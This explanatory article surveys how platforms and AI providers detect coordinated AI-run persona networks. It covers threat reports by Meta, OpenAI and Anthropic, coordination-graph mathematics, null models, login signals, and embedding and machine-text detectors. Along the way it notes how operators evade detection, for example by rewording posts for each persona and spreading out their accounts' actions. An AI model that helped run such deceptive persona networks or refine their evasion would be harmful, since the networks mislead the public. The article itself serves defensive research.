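# How platforms and AI providers detect networks of AI-run personas

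## What are AI-run persona networks, and who can see them?

A persona is an invented identity, with a name, a history and opinions, that someone presents online as a real person. A persona network is a set of personas that look independent but have a single operator. The operator may be a state agency, a marketing firm, one person working alone or, at least in principle, an AI system. Persona networks existed before AI, but people had to write each persona's posts and keep its story consistent. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of that work in many languages.

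In a fairly typical case, Meta disclosed in August 2026 that it had removed four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts linked to people in Iran, who had used AI to reach Americans with posts about US politics, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). The personas were activists, students and graphic designers supposedly living in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of them on Instagram, according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas to Sway US Political* (2026).

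### Influence operations and coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Many persona networks serve an influence operation, a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) counts an effort as an influence operation even if only part of it is covert. Personas are also used outside politics. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes a spam network, Bet Bot, that gave its fake X accounts AI-generated profile pictures. Some influence operations hardly need personas. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that broadcast its material daily on a local FM radio station.

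Platforms, the services where personas post, have their own term for the offence. Meta's policy page, *Inauthentic Behavior*, defines a broad category of complex deception by a network of inauthentic accounts, pages or groups under the same control, with the aim of misleading Meta or its users or getting round its rules. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is the more serious version, "particularly sophisticated forms of Inauthentic Behavior where false identities are central to the operation". Its operators must also use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier wording also required them to primarily seek to manipulate public debate. Meta has dropped that condition, so a purely commercial network can now qualify. The definition doesn't mention AI, so it applies in the same way whether a model or a person writes the posts.

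### How much of the work the AI does

Persona networks can rely on AI to three degrees. At the lowest, a model writes the posts and people publish them. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation of this kind in February 2026 under the name Fish Food. According to Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign*, one prompt produced seven tweets, which six X accounts then posted. The posts got anywhere from 57 to more than 150,000 views. The accounts' follower counts ranged from 827 to more than 600,000, which probably explains more of the gap in views than the wording of the tweets does.

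In more automated networks, a model decides what each account does as well as what it says. A model or program that does this is called an orchestrator. The best-known early case is a commercial service that Anthropic exposed in 2025, which ran more than 100 political personas. Claude decided when an account should like, comment on or share a post, according to Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas*. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the operators kept a structured record of each persona's attributes, past engagement and themes so that they could update many accounts at once, and that they instructed the accounts to respond with humour and sarcasm when accused of being bots.

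In the most automated networks, AI agents (programs in which a model operates other software by itself) open the accounts and run them from day to day, and the operator need only set a goal. A platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia was partly automated in this way. Anthropic found that an Istanbul technology company had used Claude to build and run the platform's network of about a thousand fake X accounts. Each account first behaved like an ordinary user's for a warm-up period, and the system regularly renewed its cookies and internet address. People still used a dashboard to set how many artificial views each target should receive.

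How much of the network AI runs affects where an investigator should look. Staff who post by hand reveal their working hours and mistakes through the accounts' activity. If a hosted model coordinates the network, the prompts contain the plan for the whole network, and the company hosting the model can read them.

### Who sees what

No single observer sees all of this. Upstream services see the email addresses, phone numbers, internet connections and web hosting they supply to an operator before the first post, but they seldom know what the operator uses them for. These traces can still be decisive. For example, shared hosting allowed Anthropic to connect roughly 70 seemingly independent news sites to one operator.

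AI providers, the companies that offer a language model as a service, see prompts and outputs. In October 2024 OpenAI described its position as "intermediate" because operators mostly used its models after acquiring internet access, email addresses and social media accounts, but before publishing finished posts or articles. It placed email and internet providers "upstream" and social media platforms "downstream". This position is an advantage partly because a provider can see an operation earlier. Platforms usually first see an operation when its content is already circulating, whereas Anthropic may see the planning, the choice of targets and the drafting, but loses sight of the operation once it goes live.

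A provider's view can also be partial from the start. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warned that operators may use different models at different points in their work. Each provider then sees only part of the activity. If the operator downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, no provider sees the prompts.

Platforms can see accounts' logins, devices and connections to one another, but not the instructions behind a post. Outside researchers, who work at universities, newspapers and analysis firms, have to start from public posts. François (2019), in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, called the gap in information between the platforms and everyone else "immense", and said that some platforms' rules prevent outsiders from collecting the data they would need. Public material sometimes exposes an operator. In early 2020 an Iranian operation wrote "U.S. navay" for "U.S.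 Navy", and Nimmo notes that researchers could follow the misspelling wherever the operators had pasted the text. Platforms can also publish some of what they know. In October 2026, CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reported that location details in one platform's transparency settings placed the accounts of a supposedly Western journalist in Iran.

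A 2024 case shows how companies that each see part of a network can combine what they know. That August, Microsoft exposed web domains that it attributed to an Iranian operation known as STORM-2035. OpenAI used the report to search its own records and found ChatGPT accounts producing material for the websites. It also found that the same people were generating posts for X and Instagram, and it shared this with other companies. Meta then confirmed that the Instagram account was linked to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at users in Scotland. Nobody had publicly connected the two campaigns before. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) later argued that this kind of exchange benefits hosting companies, software developers, platforms and open-source researchers.

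### Describing an operation and rating its reach

Investigators in these different positions need a shared way to describe what they find. Many use François's 2019 framework, which separates manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content. The actor is whoever knowingly runs the campaign and hides their role in it. Behaviour covers the techniques, from automated accounts to paid commenters, that make a few actors look like many. Content is what the posts say, and is the only one of the three that every user can see and judge. Later writers extended the framework to five parts, known as ABCDE (EU DisinfoLab, 2023). OpenAI keeps three parts but replaces content with "completions", meaning the model's outputs.

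Behaviour matters most in judging persona networks. A post by an invented student may be lawful, accurate and identical to what a real student would write, so often the only thing to object to is who is writing. When Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, it said it did so because the people behind them had coordinated and used fake accounts, not because of what they had posted.

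Investigators commonly measure an operation's reach with the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised while at the analysis firm Graphika. Outsiders can observe how far an operation's message travelled, but they can rarely tell whether it changed anyone's mind. The investigator finds the insertion point, the community where the operator first planted the message, and then looks for breakouts, the moments when people unconnected with the operation carry the message somewhere new.

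| Category | Condition | An example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | The message stays in one community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign in 2017 produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and died within a couple of hours |
| Two | It reaches new communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without breaking out on any | Spamouflage, a pro-China network, had hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter that drew reactions only from each other |
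| Three | It breaks out on several platforms | The Pizzagate and QAnon conspiracy theories, before the press covered them |
| Four | Mainstream media carry it | The *Los Angeles Times* embedded tweets from two Russian troll accounts in January 2017 |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | The musician Roger Waters repeated a false claim that Syria's White Helmets rescuers were fake |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | Russian hackers leaked Democratic Party emails in 2016, and the party's chair resigned |

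A rating applies to one moment, so an operation can climb the scale and later fall back. The rating is also only an approximation of potential impact. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, covertly organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring firearms, which puts the episode in Category Six, but fewer than a dozen protesters turned up on one side and about 60 on the other. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* also objects that the scale suits operations seeking virality and fits other kinds less well. Reach is a poor guide to concealment. A network could stay in Category One for years because nobody has noticed it, while the Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four by broadcasting daily.

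### From takedowns to threat reports

Platforms were removing persona networks before language models could write for them. Meta has published findings on coordinated influence operations since 2017, according to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). By October 2019, the company had announced and taken down more than 50 networks in a single year, its head of cybersecurity policy wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019).

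AI providers joined in 2024. OpenAI's first report on influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), came out on 30 May and covered five operations that the company had disrupted in the previous three months. Two were Russian (Bad Grammar and Doppelganger), one was the Chinese network Spamouflage, one was Iranian, and one was run by STOIC, a commercial company in Israel. The operators used the models to write comments and articles, translate, debug code, and make up names and biographies for accounts. Some also used them to write replies to their own posts, to give an impression of activity. All five operations mixed AI text with older material such as handwritten posts and copied memes, and none rose above Category Two. Operators also carelessly published messages in which the model had refused their request. Nimmo, who had by then moved to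 OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI had helped with volume and translation but had not solved the main problem, distribution.

Companies have reported regularly since then. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) put the company's total at over 40 networks since February 2024, including those used for scams and hacking. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026, and Meta has moved from quarterly to half-yearly reports. Reach has grown in at least one case. CNA reported that in October 2026 OpenAI gave its first Category Five rating, to a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America and had likely prompted public comment from politicians in several countries.

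### The problem every operator faces

CNA's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to help create fake Facebook personas, avoid detection* describes one of the operations that OpenAI disrupted in 2026. A team that probably worked for a private Chinese technology company used ChatGPT to polish a report on how to use Facebook. The report called for "real, trustworthy" personas who post about daily life, work and current affairs, and who interact with one another to amplify the message. The accounts were to have backups and be handled separately so that Facebook would not detect the coordination.

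The personas have to look unrelated but work together, and these aims conflict. A hundred personas are worth more to an operator than one only if they promote the same goal, so somebody or something has to tell them what that goal is. But a hundred strangers would not share the same instructions, tools, schedules and internet connections. Whatever the personas share behind the scenes, their common source, can reveal that one operator controls them all.

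## How do platforms find accounts that are run together?

The first tools for catching fake accounts judged each account separately. They used how often it posted, whom it followed and how it wrote to estimate the chance that software was running it. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) explained that this fails against organised campaigns because each account can look innocuous, and the suspicious pattern appears only when several are compared. For example, a group of accounts is unlikely to pass usernames around by coincidence, even though a username change on any one of them would look ordinary. One group of six Twitter accounts shared seven usernames, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to be raising money from both Trump's supporters and his opponents. The researchers also ran a bot detector on the accounts flagged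 in three of their case studies, and in two of the three, most of the accounts scored as human.

Language models have made it even harder to detect these networks by examining accounts one at a time. Early bots wrote awkward, repetitive text because their operators relied on templates and small paraphrasing programs. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) reviews the argument that these signs disappear once capable models are cheap. *TeleTwin* (2026) notes that bot detectors trained on older data lost accuracy on a simulated botnet driven by a language model. Sophisticated operations also mix automated accounts with accounts run by people, so even a perfect bot detector would miss part of the network.

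Comparing accounts relies on the assumption that legitimate users behave in somewhat unique ways, which *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) calls central to the field. Two strangers may post the same link in the same hour once, but they seldom do it week after week. Investigators therefore draw a line between two accounts when their behaviour is more alike than chance would explain, producing a network called a coordination graph. This method requires no labelled examples of earlier campaigns and works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the posts.

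### From posts to a coordination graph

Many later studies follow the procedure that Pacheco and colleagues set out. The investigator first guesses what the operator needs the accounts to do. To promote a website, the accounts must post links to it, so the investigator collects links. If the operator wants to boost certain posts, the investigator collects reposts. The investigator can also collect the accounts replied to, the images posted, the order of hashtags, or the half-hour slots in which each account is active.

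The investigator then builds a table of how often each account used each item, with one row per account and one column per item, and drops accounts with too little activity to compare. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, keep only accounts with at least ten relevant posts and ignore any item that fewer than ten accounts used. The second filter would hide six personas promoting a link that nobody else posts.

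Sharing an obscure link says more about two accounts than sharing a famous one, so each count is multiplied by a weight that falls as the item becomes more popular:

weight of an item = ln(1 + N ÷ n)

Here N is the number of accounts in the table and n is the number that used the item. Each account is now a list of weighted counts, or a vector. The similarity of accounts A and B is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, a and b:

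similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two accounts' values for each item. Dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths stops an account from looking similar to everyone merely because it posts a lot. The result is 0 if the accounts have no items in common and 1 if they used the same items in the same proportions.

Suppose there are 1,000 accounts. Two popular links were each posted by 500 of them, and four rare links by ten each. The popular links get a weight of ln 3, or about 1.10, and the rare ones ln 101, or about 4.62. Four of the accounts posted these links:

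| Account | Popular 1 | Popular 2 | Rare 1 | Rare 2 | Rare 3 | Rare 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A and B share two of their three links, and so do C and D. Without weights, both pairs have a similarity of 0.67. With weights, A and B score (2 × 4.62²) ÷ (2 × 4.62² + 1.10²), or about 0.97. C and D share only the popular links, so they score (2 × 1.10²) ÷ (2 × 1.10² + 4.62²), or about 0.10.

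The next step is to discard the weaker links. Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 1% of links when comparing images and the top 0.5% when comparing reposts or posting times, then treated each set of accounts that remained connected as a group. Other studies also remove accounts that aren't central enough. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) measures this with eigenvector centrality, which is high for accounts that resemble many other well-connected accounts. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) chose its cut-offs based on how dense the remaining groups were. This filtering can remove most accounts. In *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), which merged five kinds of signal and ignored groups of fewer than six accounts, 49,333 accounts had some measurable similarity to another account, but only 542 were left in the final 11 groups.

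A group in the graph may be honest. On one day before the 2018 US midterm elections, the largest group Pacheco and colleagues found was 404 accounts using Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted to the president about gun deaths on its users' behalf. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) describe the accounts flagged in data from the 2019 UK election as coordinated rather than inauthentic, because public tweets could not show whether the people behind them were genuine.

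### When is a resemblance surprising?

A fixed cut-off for similarity ignores how active the accounts are, and people who use hundreds of hashtags inevitably use many of the same ones. In hashtag data from a Cuban operation, Silva and colleagues found two pairs of accounts with a similarity of about 0.74. The less active pair would overlap that much by chance less than 1% of the time, but the more active pair overlapped less than the typical pair of unrelated accounts that posted as much. The median similarity expected by chance rose from about 0.2 for accounts with ten hashtag uses to above 0.9 for accounts with 500.

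Their remedy is a null model, a simulation of what the data would look like if nobody were coordinating. It hands out items at random while roughly preserving how active each account is and how popular each item is. After 100,000 random draws for a pair's activity levels, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) ÷ (1 + 100,000)

where b is the number of draws at least as similar as the real pair. A small p-value means that activity and popularity alone would rarely produce such a resemblance. The approach ranked accounts almost perfectly for one Venezuelan operation and worse than guessing for one Iranian operation, so it depends heavily on what the operator's accounts actually do.

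Whether a group can be detected also depends on what the investigator attributes to chance. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) examined how closely in time accounts acted on the same items, using seven types of action in 26 known operations. When they treated rushes to viral posts as chance, 36% of the combinations of operation and action fell in the range where fast methods should detect the group. The figure was 84% when they treated daily rhythms and viral rushes as possible coordination, but genuine accounts then looked more coordinated too. I don't think statistics alone can settle this choice, because an operator's personas may well rush to a viral post at the same time as everyone else.

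### The problem of five billion pairs

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts, so 100,000 accounts form about 5 billion pairs. A test that wrongly links one in a million unrelated pairs would produce about 5,000 false links. A network of 100 personas has only 4,950 pairs, so even if the test caught every one of them, about half the links it found would be false.

False links are hard to tell from real ones because genuine users also form clusters, around football clubs, singers and causes. If the false links were scattered at random, most would join isolated pairs, and the personas would stand out as a tight cluster. Under one definition of chance, Iannucci and colleagues estimated that 51 of their combinations were too weak for any test to detect the operation reliably. A search still found a group significantly denser than chance in 47 of them, but the group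 contained significantly more of the operation's accounts than a random selection in only 15. A dense cluster is therefore only a reason to investigate.

Combining independent signals reduces false matches because their error rates multiply. Suppose that shared links, reply targets and posting times each wrongly match one unrelated pair of accounts in a thousand. Among 5 billion pairs, any one signal would produce 5 million false matches. Requiring two signals to agree cuts this to 5,000, and requiring all three cuts it to about five. But the signals are seldom fully independent. Two fans of the same singer may match on all three because they share the same links, reply to the same people and post during the same concert.

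In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) test each signal separately, using a stricter threshold to allow for the number of comparisons. They then count how many signals still link the same two accounts. In 16 of 26 campaigns, the operation's accounts scored significantly higher on this count than genuine accounts discussing similar topics.

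Network size matters too. Iannucci and colleagues convert each p-value into a score, −ln p − 1, which averages zero for unrelated accounts. Suppose that k of n accounts belong to the network, and that M independent signals are equally strong. One standard test can then detect that a network exists once the average score of its pairs on each signal exceeds

√n ÷ ((k − 1) × √M)

With a single signal and 100 personas among 100,000 accounts, the required score is about 3.2, or a typical p-value of about 0.015. With 1,000 personas, it falls to about 0.32, or a typical p-value of 0.27, which would not be significant for any single pair. Using four signals instead of one halves the required score. An operator who adds personas that all behave alike therefore makes the network easier to detect, even if no two of them look suspicious together.

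The formula overstates the benefit of combining signals because it is based on every member resembling every other on every signal. Real operations divide the work, with some accounts reposting and others replying. In the 26 operations, a typical pair of accounts that shared anything did so in only about 1.3 of the seven types of action. Every operation that was in the easily detectable range with pooled signals was already there on at least one type of action.

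Another approach is to compare fewer pairs. Di Marco and colleagues used UK election data covering 1,179,659 users, who form almost 700 billion pairs, so they compared only the most influential spreaders. This is practical, but it leaves out personas that are seldom reposted. Platforms can narrow the search better because they know which accounts connect from the same place.

### The signals that only platforms hold

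*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes Facebook's SynchroTrap, which ran on both Facebook and Instagram. The system recorded each action as an account, a time and a constraint, meaning something the attacker would struggle to vary, such as the internet address the account connected from or the page or user the attacker had to promote. Two accounts' actions matched if they had the same constraint and occurred within a set period of each other, such as an hour. To measure how similar two accounts were, the system divided the number of matched actions by the number of actions either account had taken. It then grouped accounts that stayed similar for about a week. It compared only accounts that shared an address or target, so it could skip most of the possible pairs.

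SynchroTrap relies on two economic constraints. Attackers have a limited number of machines, and their customers want a certain number of likes or followers by a deadline. In one case, 450 accounts advertising diet pills uploaded photos for a week while switching among a handful of IP addresses. In a single month, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns, and security specialists who checked a random sample judged over 99% of the detections correct. Attackers could evade it by spreading out their accounts' actions, but the accounts could then do less. Most of the evidence comes from bulk abuse, where campaigns often involve thousands of accounts. It would be much harder to detect thirty personas that spread out their actions and each used a separate connection.

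Since 21 November 2025, X has made some of its private account information public through an "About this account" panel, which shows the country where an account is based, when it joined and its username changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025), which objects that the feature puts users at risk. Within hours of the launch, X removed some information about where accounts had been created, Fortune (2025) reported. Axios (2025) reported that a pro-Trump account with over 50,000 followers appeared to be based in Nigeria and had connected through the Nigerian app store. X infers location from where users often connect, and warns that travel and virtual private networks can distort it, according to Outlook Business' *X Rolls Out 'About this account' Feature*. One wrong country is therefore weak evidence, but if twenty accounts claimed to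 be in different American cities and all connected from the same foreign country, that would be much stronger evidence that they were run together.

Much less is public about how platforms use devices and recovery details (the phone number or email address that restores access to a locked account). Neither the main attributes listed for SynchroTrap nor the details reported from X's panel include them. Platforms probably have good reason not to disclose this, since an operator who knew which details they compared would vary those first.

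Twitter used to publish the name of the app that sent each tweet. Pote and colleagues studied this field in 43 operations that the company took down between 2018 and 2021. They found 12 accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency that reposted real and fake news through five apps. Activity on four of the apps rose and fell in the same hours, which suggests that one operator was behind them all. Adding the app name to five other signals modestly improved detection in almost every campaign they tested. X has since withdrawn the field, so outsiders can no longer use this signal.

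Shared tools can also mislead. Pote and colleagues' graph joined a Turkish group of apps to a Russian one only because both had users who also used Hootsuite, a commercial tool for scheduling posts. Traces left by AI agents can mislead in the same way. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) had six AI web agents visit test sites and could distinguish all of them from humans and from one another by their network and browser characteristics. Tools meant to disguise the agents often made them easier to spot. But these characteristics identify the software, so two unrelated customers of the same agent might look much the same.

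### Behaviour change as a signal

Operators can repurpose accounts or change how the accounts behave to escape detection. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) looks for these changes. It represents each account's history as a string of symbols: T for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply and a dot for a long pause. A second string records whether posts contained text, links, hashtags, images or mentions.

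They tried several ways of cutting up and comparing these strings. The version that worked best on state-backed campaigns starts a new segment after a long pause and compares each segment, x, with the next, y:

distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) ÷ max(C(x), C(y))

C is the compressed length of a string, and xy is the two segments joined. If the second segment repeats the first, the joined string compresses to almost the same length as the first segment alone, so the distance is close to zero. An account's distances go into two ten-bar histograms, one for actions and one for content. A classifier compares the 20 bar heights with those of accounts whose status is already known.

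Genuine users tended to change moderately. Some bots hardly changed, while others changed abruptly, perhaps because an operator had given them a new purpose. Accounts in the same campaign tended to change in similar ways, and the patterns differed between campaigns. The researchers tested the method on 32 Twitter information operations, each with an equal number of ordinary accounts. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of targets found, was 0.88, compared with 0.76 for posting times, 0.56 for hashtags and 0.53 for reposts.

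The comparison favours the new method because its classifier was trained on other labelled accounts from the same campaign, whereas the older methods are designed to work without labels. Half the accounts in each test also belonged to the operation, a far higher share than an investigator would find on a real platform. The results are good evidence for using behaviour change to find the rest of a network once some members are known, but weaker evidence that it could uncover a new network.

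### Chinese-language accounts on Japanese-language X

Some networks make less effort to hide. Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, studied all posts from May 2024 to March 2026 that X's classifier had labelled as Japanese. Japanese normally mixes Chinese characters with kana, the Japanese syllabic scripts, so they used a low share of kana to identify accounts that posted mainly in Chinese. They kept only accounts with at least 13 posts, which left 1,065,150.

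To test for coordination, the researchers removed emoji, links, usernames and spacing from posts, then looked for wordings that more than three accounts had posted and that at least one account had posted more than three times. They counted an account as coordinated if such wordings made up at least half of its posts. The clean-up was essential because the most common wording appeared in 65.6 million posts, of which only 2,327 matched exactly beforehand.

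This test classified 734,173 accounts, or 68.9%, as coordinated. Over a single month, it flagged 10.7% of Japanese-language accounts, compared with 63.0% of the Chinese-language accounts. By the time the researchers checked, X had suspended 96.8% of the coordinated accounts but only 22.0% of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts. The difference supports the method, although X doesn't publish its reasons for individual suspensions.

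The accounts left traces besides their wording. X's account numbers encode when each account was created, and the median gap between the creation of one coordinated account and the next was 8.9 seconds, which points to bulk registration. The median account posted for about 1.8 days. More than half of the accounts' mentions were of other coordinated accounts. Political claims made up 0.038% of their posts, while offers of easy money and similar solicitations made up 22.6%. One surge in activity came in November 2024, days after X began paying users based on engagement, but the researchers couldn't show that the payments caused it.

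We may learn little about careful political operations from these accounts. The method finds networks that repeat themselves, so it can't measure how many others vary their wording. The selection also excluded operations that posted mainly in Japanese, the ones most likely to persuade a Japanese audience.

### What survives when every persona writes different text

Ichikawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a network that uses a model to word each post differently. Exact matching fails against such a network, though subtler features of the wording may still reveal a common source. The other signals depend on what the personas have to do together.

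The best test in these studies used fox8, a botnet of 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts promoting cryptocurrency scams and other harmful content. Ariyarathne and colleagues compared it with an equal number of genuine accounts. Either reposts or posting times alone were enough to identify essentially all the bots with hardly any false alarms. But the fox8 accounts frequently amplified one another and posted at different hours from the genuine users in the sample, so a network that did neither would be harder to find.

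Shared hashtags proved less reliable. In 2020, Pacheco and colleagues anticipated that operators would use a language model to paraphrase their posts, and conjectured that the paraphrases would keep the same hashtags. They found 1,809 coordinated accounts by looking for identical hashtag sequences in tweets from late 2018. But hashtags identified only 21% of the bots in fox8.

Shared links and reply targets should remain useful signals when the operator's goal requires them. A network promoting an obscure website has to post its address eventually, and the coordination graph gives rare links the most weight. Personas that only express similar opinions in different conversations don't need to share links, reposts or reply targets, so they may have none in common.

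Login addresses and registration patterns don't depend on the text either. Rewriting every post therefore hinders outside researchers more than platforms, because platforms hold most of the connection records that can still link the accounts.

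## Can the wording of posts reveal a common source?

Copied text used to be one of the easiest ways to find a persona network. An operator with one writer and fifty accounts had to reuse sentences, and anyone could search for a suspicious sentence online to see who else had posted it. A shared mistake, such as the Iranian operation's "U.S. navay", was an even better clue to a common source.

A language model can easily reword a post for every persona. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Spam Reviews*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave three models the details of an Amazon product and one genuine review of it, then asked for five positive reviews that read as if different customers had written them. They measured the shared wording among each product's reviews with BLEU, which runs from 0 for no shared phrases to 1 for identical text. The average scores were only 0.03 to 0.10, even though the same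 prompt had produced all five reviews.

*TeleTwin* tested how rewording affects detection. The researchers inserted invented campaigns into real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels, so they knew which channels belonged to each campaign. Every campaign channel imitated the voice of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover. The researchers scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random genuine one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A search for identical posts scored 1 when the channels copied a text, but only 0.36 to 0.53 when a model reworded it for each channel.

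### Refusals posted by mistake

Early operators sometimes published a model's refusals along with its posts. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. The phrase alone was weak evidence that an account was AI-run, since 76 of 100 sampled accounts probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output. But some of the others repeatedly linked to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets. The researchers identified the accounts in their search results that linked to any of these sites as the fox8 botnet, named after one of the sites.

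The operator's requests for harmful, hateful or negative content produced 81.3% of the 1,205 tweets containing refusals, and requests for things ChatGPT couldn't do, such as browsing Twitter, produced another 12.3%. These proportions are a poor guide to the botnet's other posts, since harmless prompts seldom produce refusals.

Yang and Menczer expected operators to stop mistakenly posting refusals, because a simple keyword filter would catch them and open-weight models without safeguards would not produce them. Refusals still appeared in operations that OpenAI exposed in 2024, but only a careless operator would post them now. Even with fox8, the refusals only showed that the accounts had used ChatGPT, while the shared websites connected the accounts to each other.

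### Closeness of meaning

Rewording a post often leaves some phrases intact. A near-duplicate detector lists the words and two-word phrases in each post, gives rare ones more weight, and compares the lists using the same cosine formula as a coordination graph. *TeleTwin* counted two posts as near-duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.6 and they appeared within six hours of each other. This worked fairly well (AUC 0.86 to 0.93) for reworded campaigns about invented organisations, whose names the posts had to repeat. The AUC fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 for vague rumours with no distinctive names.

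Embeddings can find similarities that don't depend on shared words. An embedding model turns each post into a list of numbers, and posts with similar meanings get similar lists. A multilingual model does this across languages, so a Russian post can match its English translation. The researchers counted posts as a match at a similarity of 0.85 or more, then scored each pair of channels:

score of a pair = number of matches ÷ √(posts by A × posts by B)

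The division corrects for how much each channel posts. A channel's total is the sum of its five highest pair scores.

This method found every campaign in which each channel promoted the message four times a day. The AUC was 1.00 even when half the channels wrote in Russian, or when each one restated the claim in its own voice. But when the channels spread a vague rumour only once a day, on average no more than one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

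A simple calculation helps explain the difference. Suppose each campaign post matches one post from every other campaign channel. A channel with ten cover posts and four campaign posts a day publishes 98 posts in a week, and 28 of them match. Each pair scores 28 ÷ 98, or about 0.29, and a channel's total is about 1.43. With one campaign post a day, each pair scores 7 ÷ 77, or about 0.09, and the total is about 0.45. Among the genuine channels the researchers measured over one week, the median total was 0.14, but one in ten scored above 0.44. The quieter campaign therefore looks much like a group of news channels that relay the same agencies.

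Embeddings also work less well if many genuine users write or polish their posts with similar AI models. The researchers ran a second test in which one model wrote the posts of both the campaign and the ordinary channels. The ordinary channels' median total was about 40 times higher than in the real data, and the AUC for a reworded campaign fell to about 0.6, though the campaign channels also published more cover posts than in the first test. This test exaggerates the problem, because real users don't all rely on one model or react to the same small set of headlines.

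### Repeated arguments and the operator's own language

Personas that share no sentences may still make the same points. This is weak evidence of a common source if the points are common, because supporters of any cause borrow one another's arguments. An unusual combination of points is stronger evidence. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The report listed immigration, living conditions, far-right links and US tariffs among its themes. Investigators then found accounts on several platforms whose memes accused Takaichi of far-right connections and complained about the effect of tariffs on Japanese agriculture, all under a hashtag named in the report. Many people in Japan might make either complaint, but few unconnected people would make both under the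 same obscure hashtag.

The hashtag meant "right-wing symbiont", but the Japanese was unidiomatic. In November 2025, accounts began posting the same memes with a more natural version of the phrase. One YouTube channel had used both versions with the same video, which suggested to OpenAI that the same operators had corrected their hashtag. The correction connected the earlier posts to the later ones. Awkward phrasing alone wouldn't have done so, since many non-native speakers might write awkward Japanese.

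Such slips are probably rarer now that models can translate a whole post into natural Japanese. The remaining mistakes are likely to be in text that people write themselves, such as slogans and hashtags. Every persona has to copy a hashtag exactly for it to work, so they would all repeat any mistake in it.

### How detectors of machine-written text work

A different approach is to ask whether a machine wrote the posts at all. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, describe two main kinds of detector. One kind measures how predictable the text is. A language model generates text by giving every possible next word a probability, and it tends to choose likely words, while people are more erratic. The detector runs the text through a model and calculates its average surprise:

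average surprise = −(1 ÷ n) × the sum of ln p for each word

Here n is the number of words (in practice, word fragments) and p is the probability the model gave each word, given the words before it. A low average suggests that a machine wrote the text. The detector rarely has access to the model that wrote the text, so it usually has to use another model as a stand-in. Binoculars, a well-known detector of this kind, compares the predictions of two related models. The other kind of detector is a classifier that learns what distinguishes human from machine text by training on examples of both.

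Short posts are difficult for both kinds because they contain little evidence. If each word's surprise varied independently, the average over a 20-word post would be about 3.5 times as noisy as the average over a 250-word article. One odd name or piece of slang in a short post can change the result.

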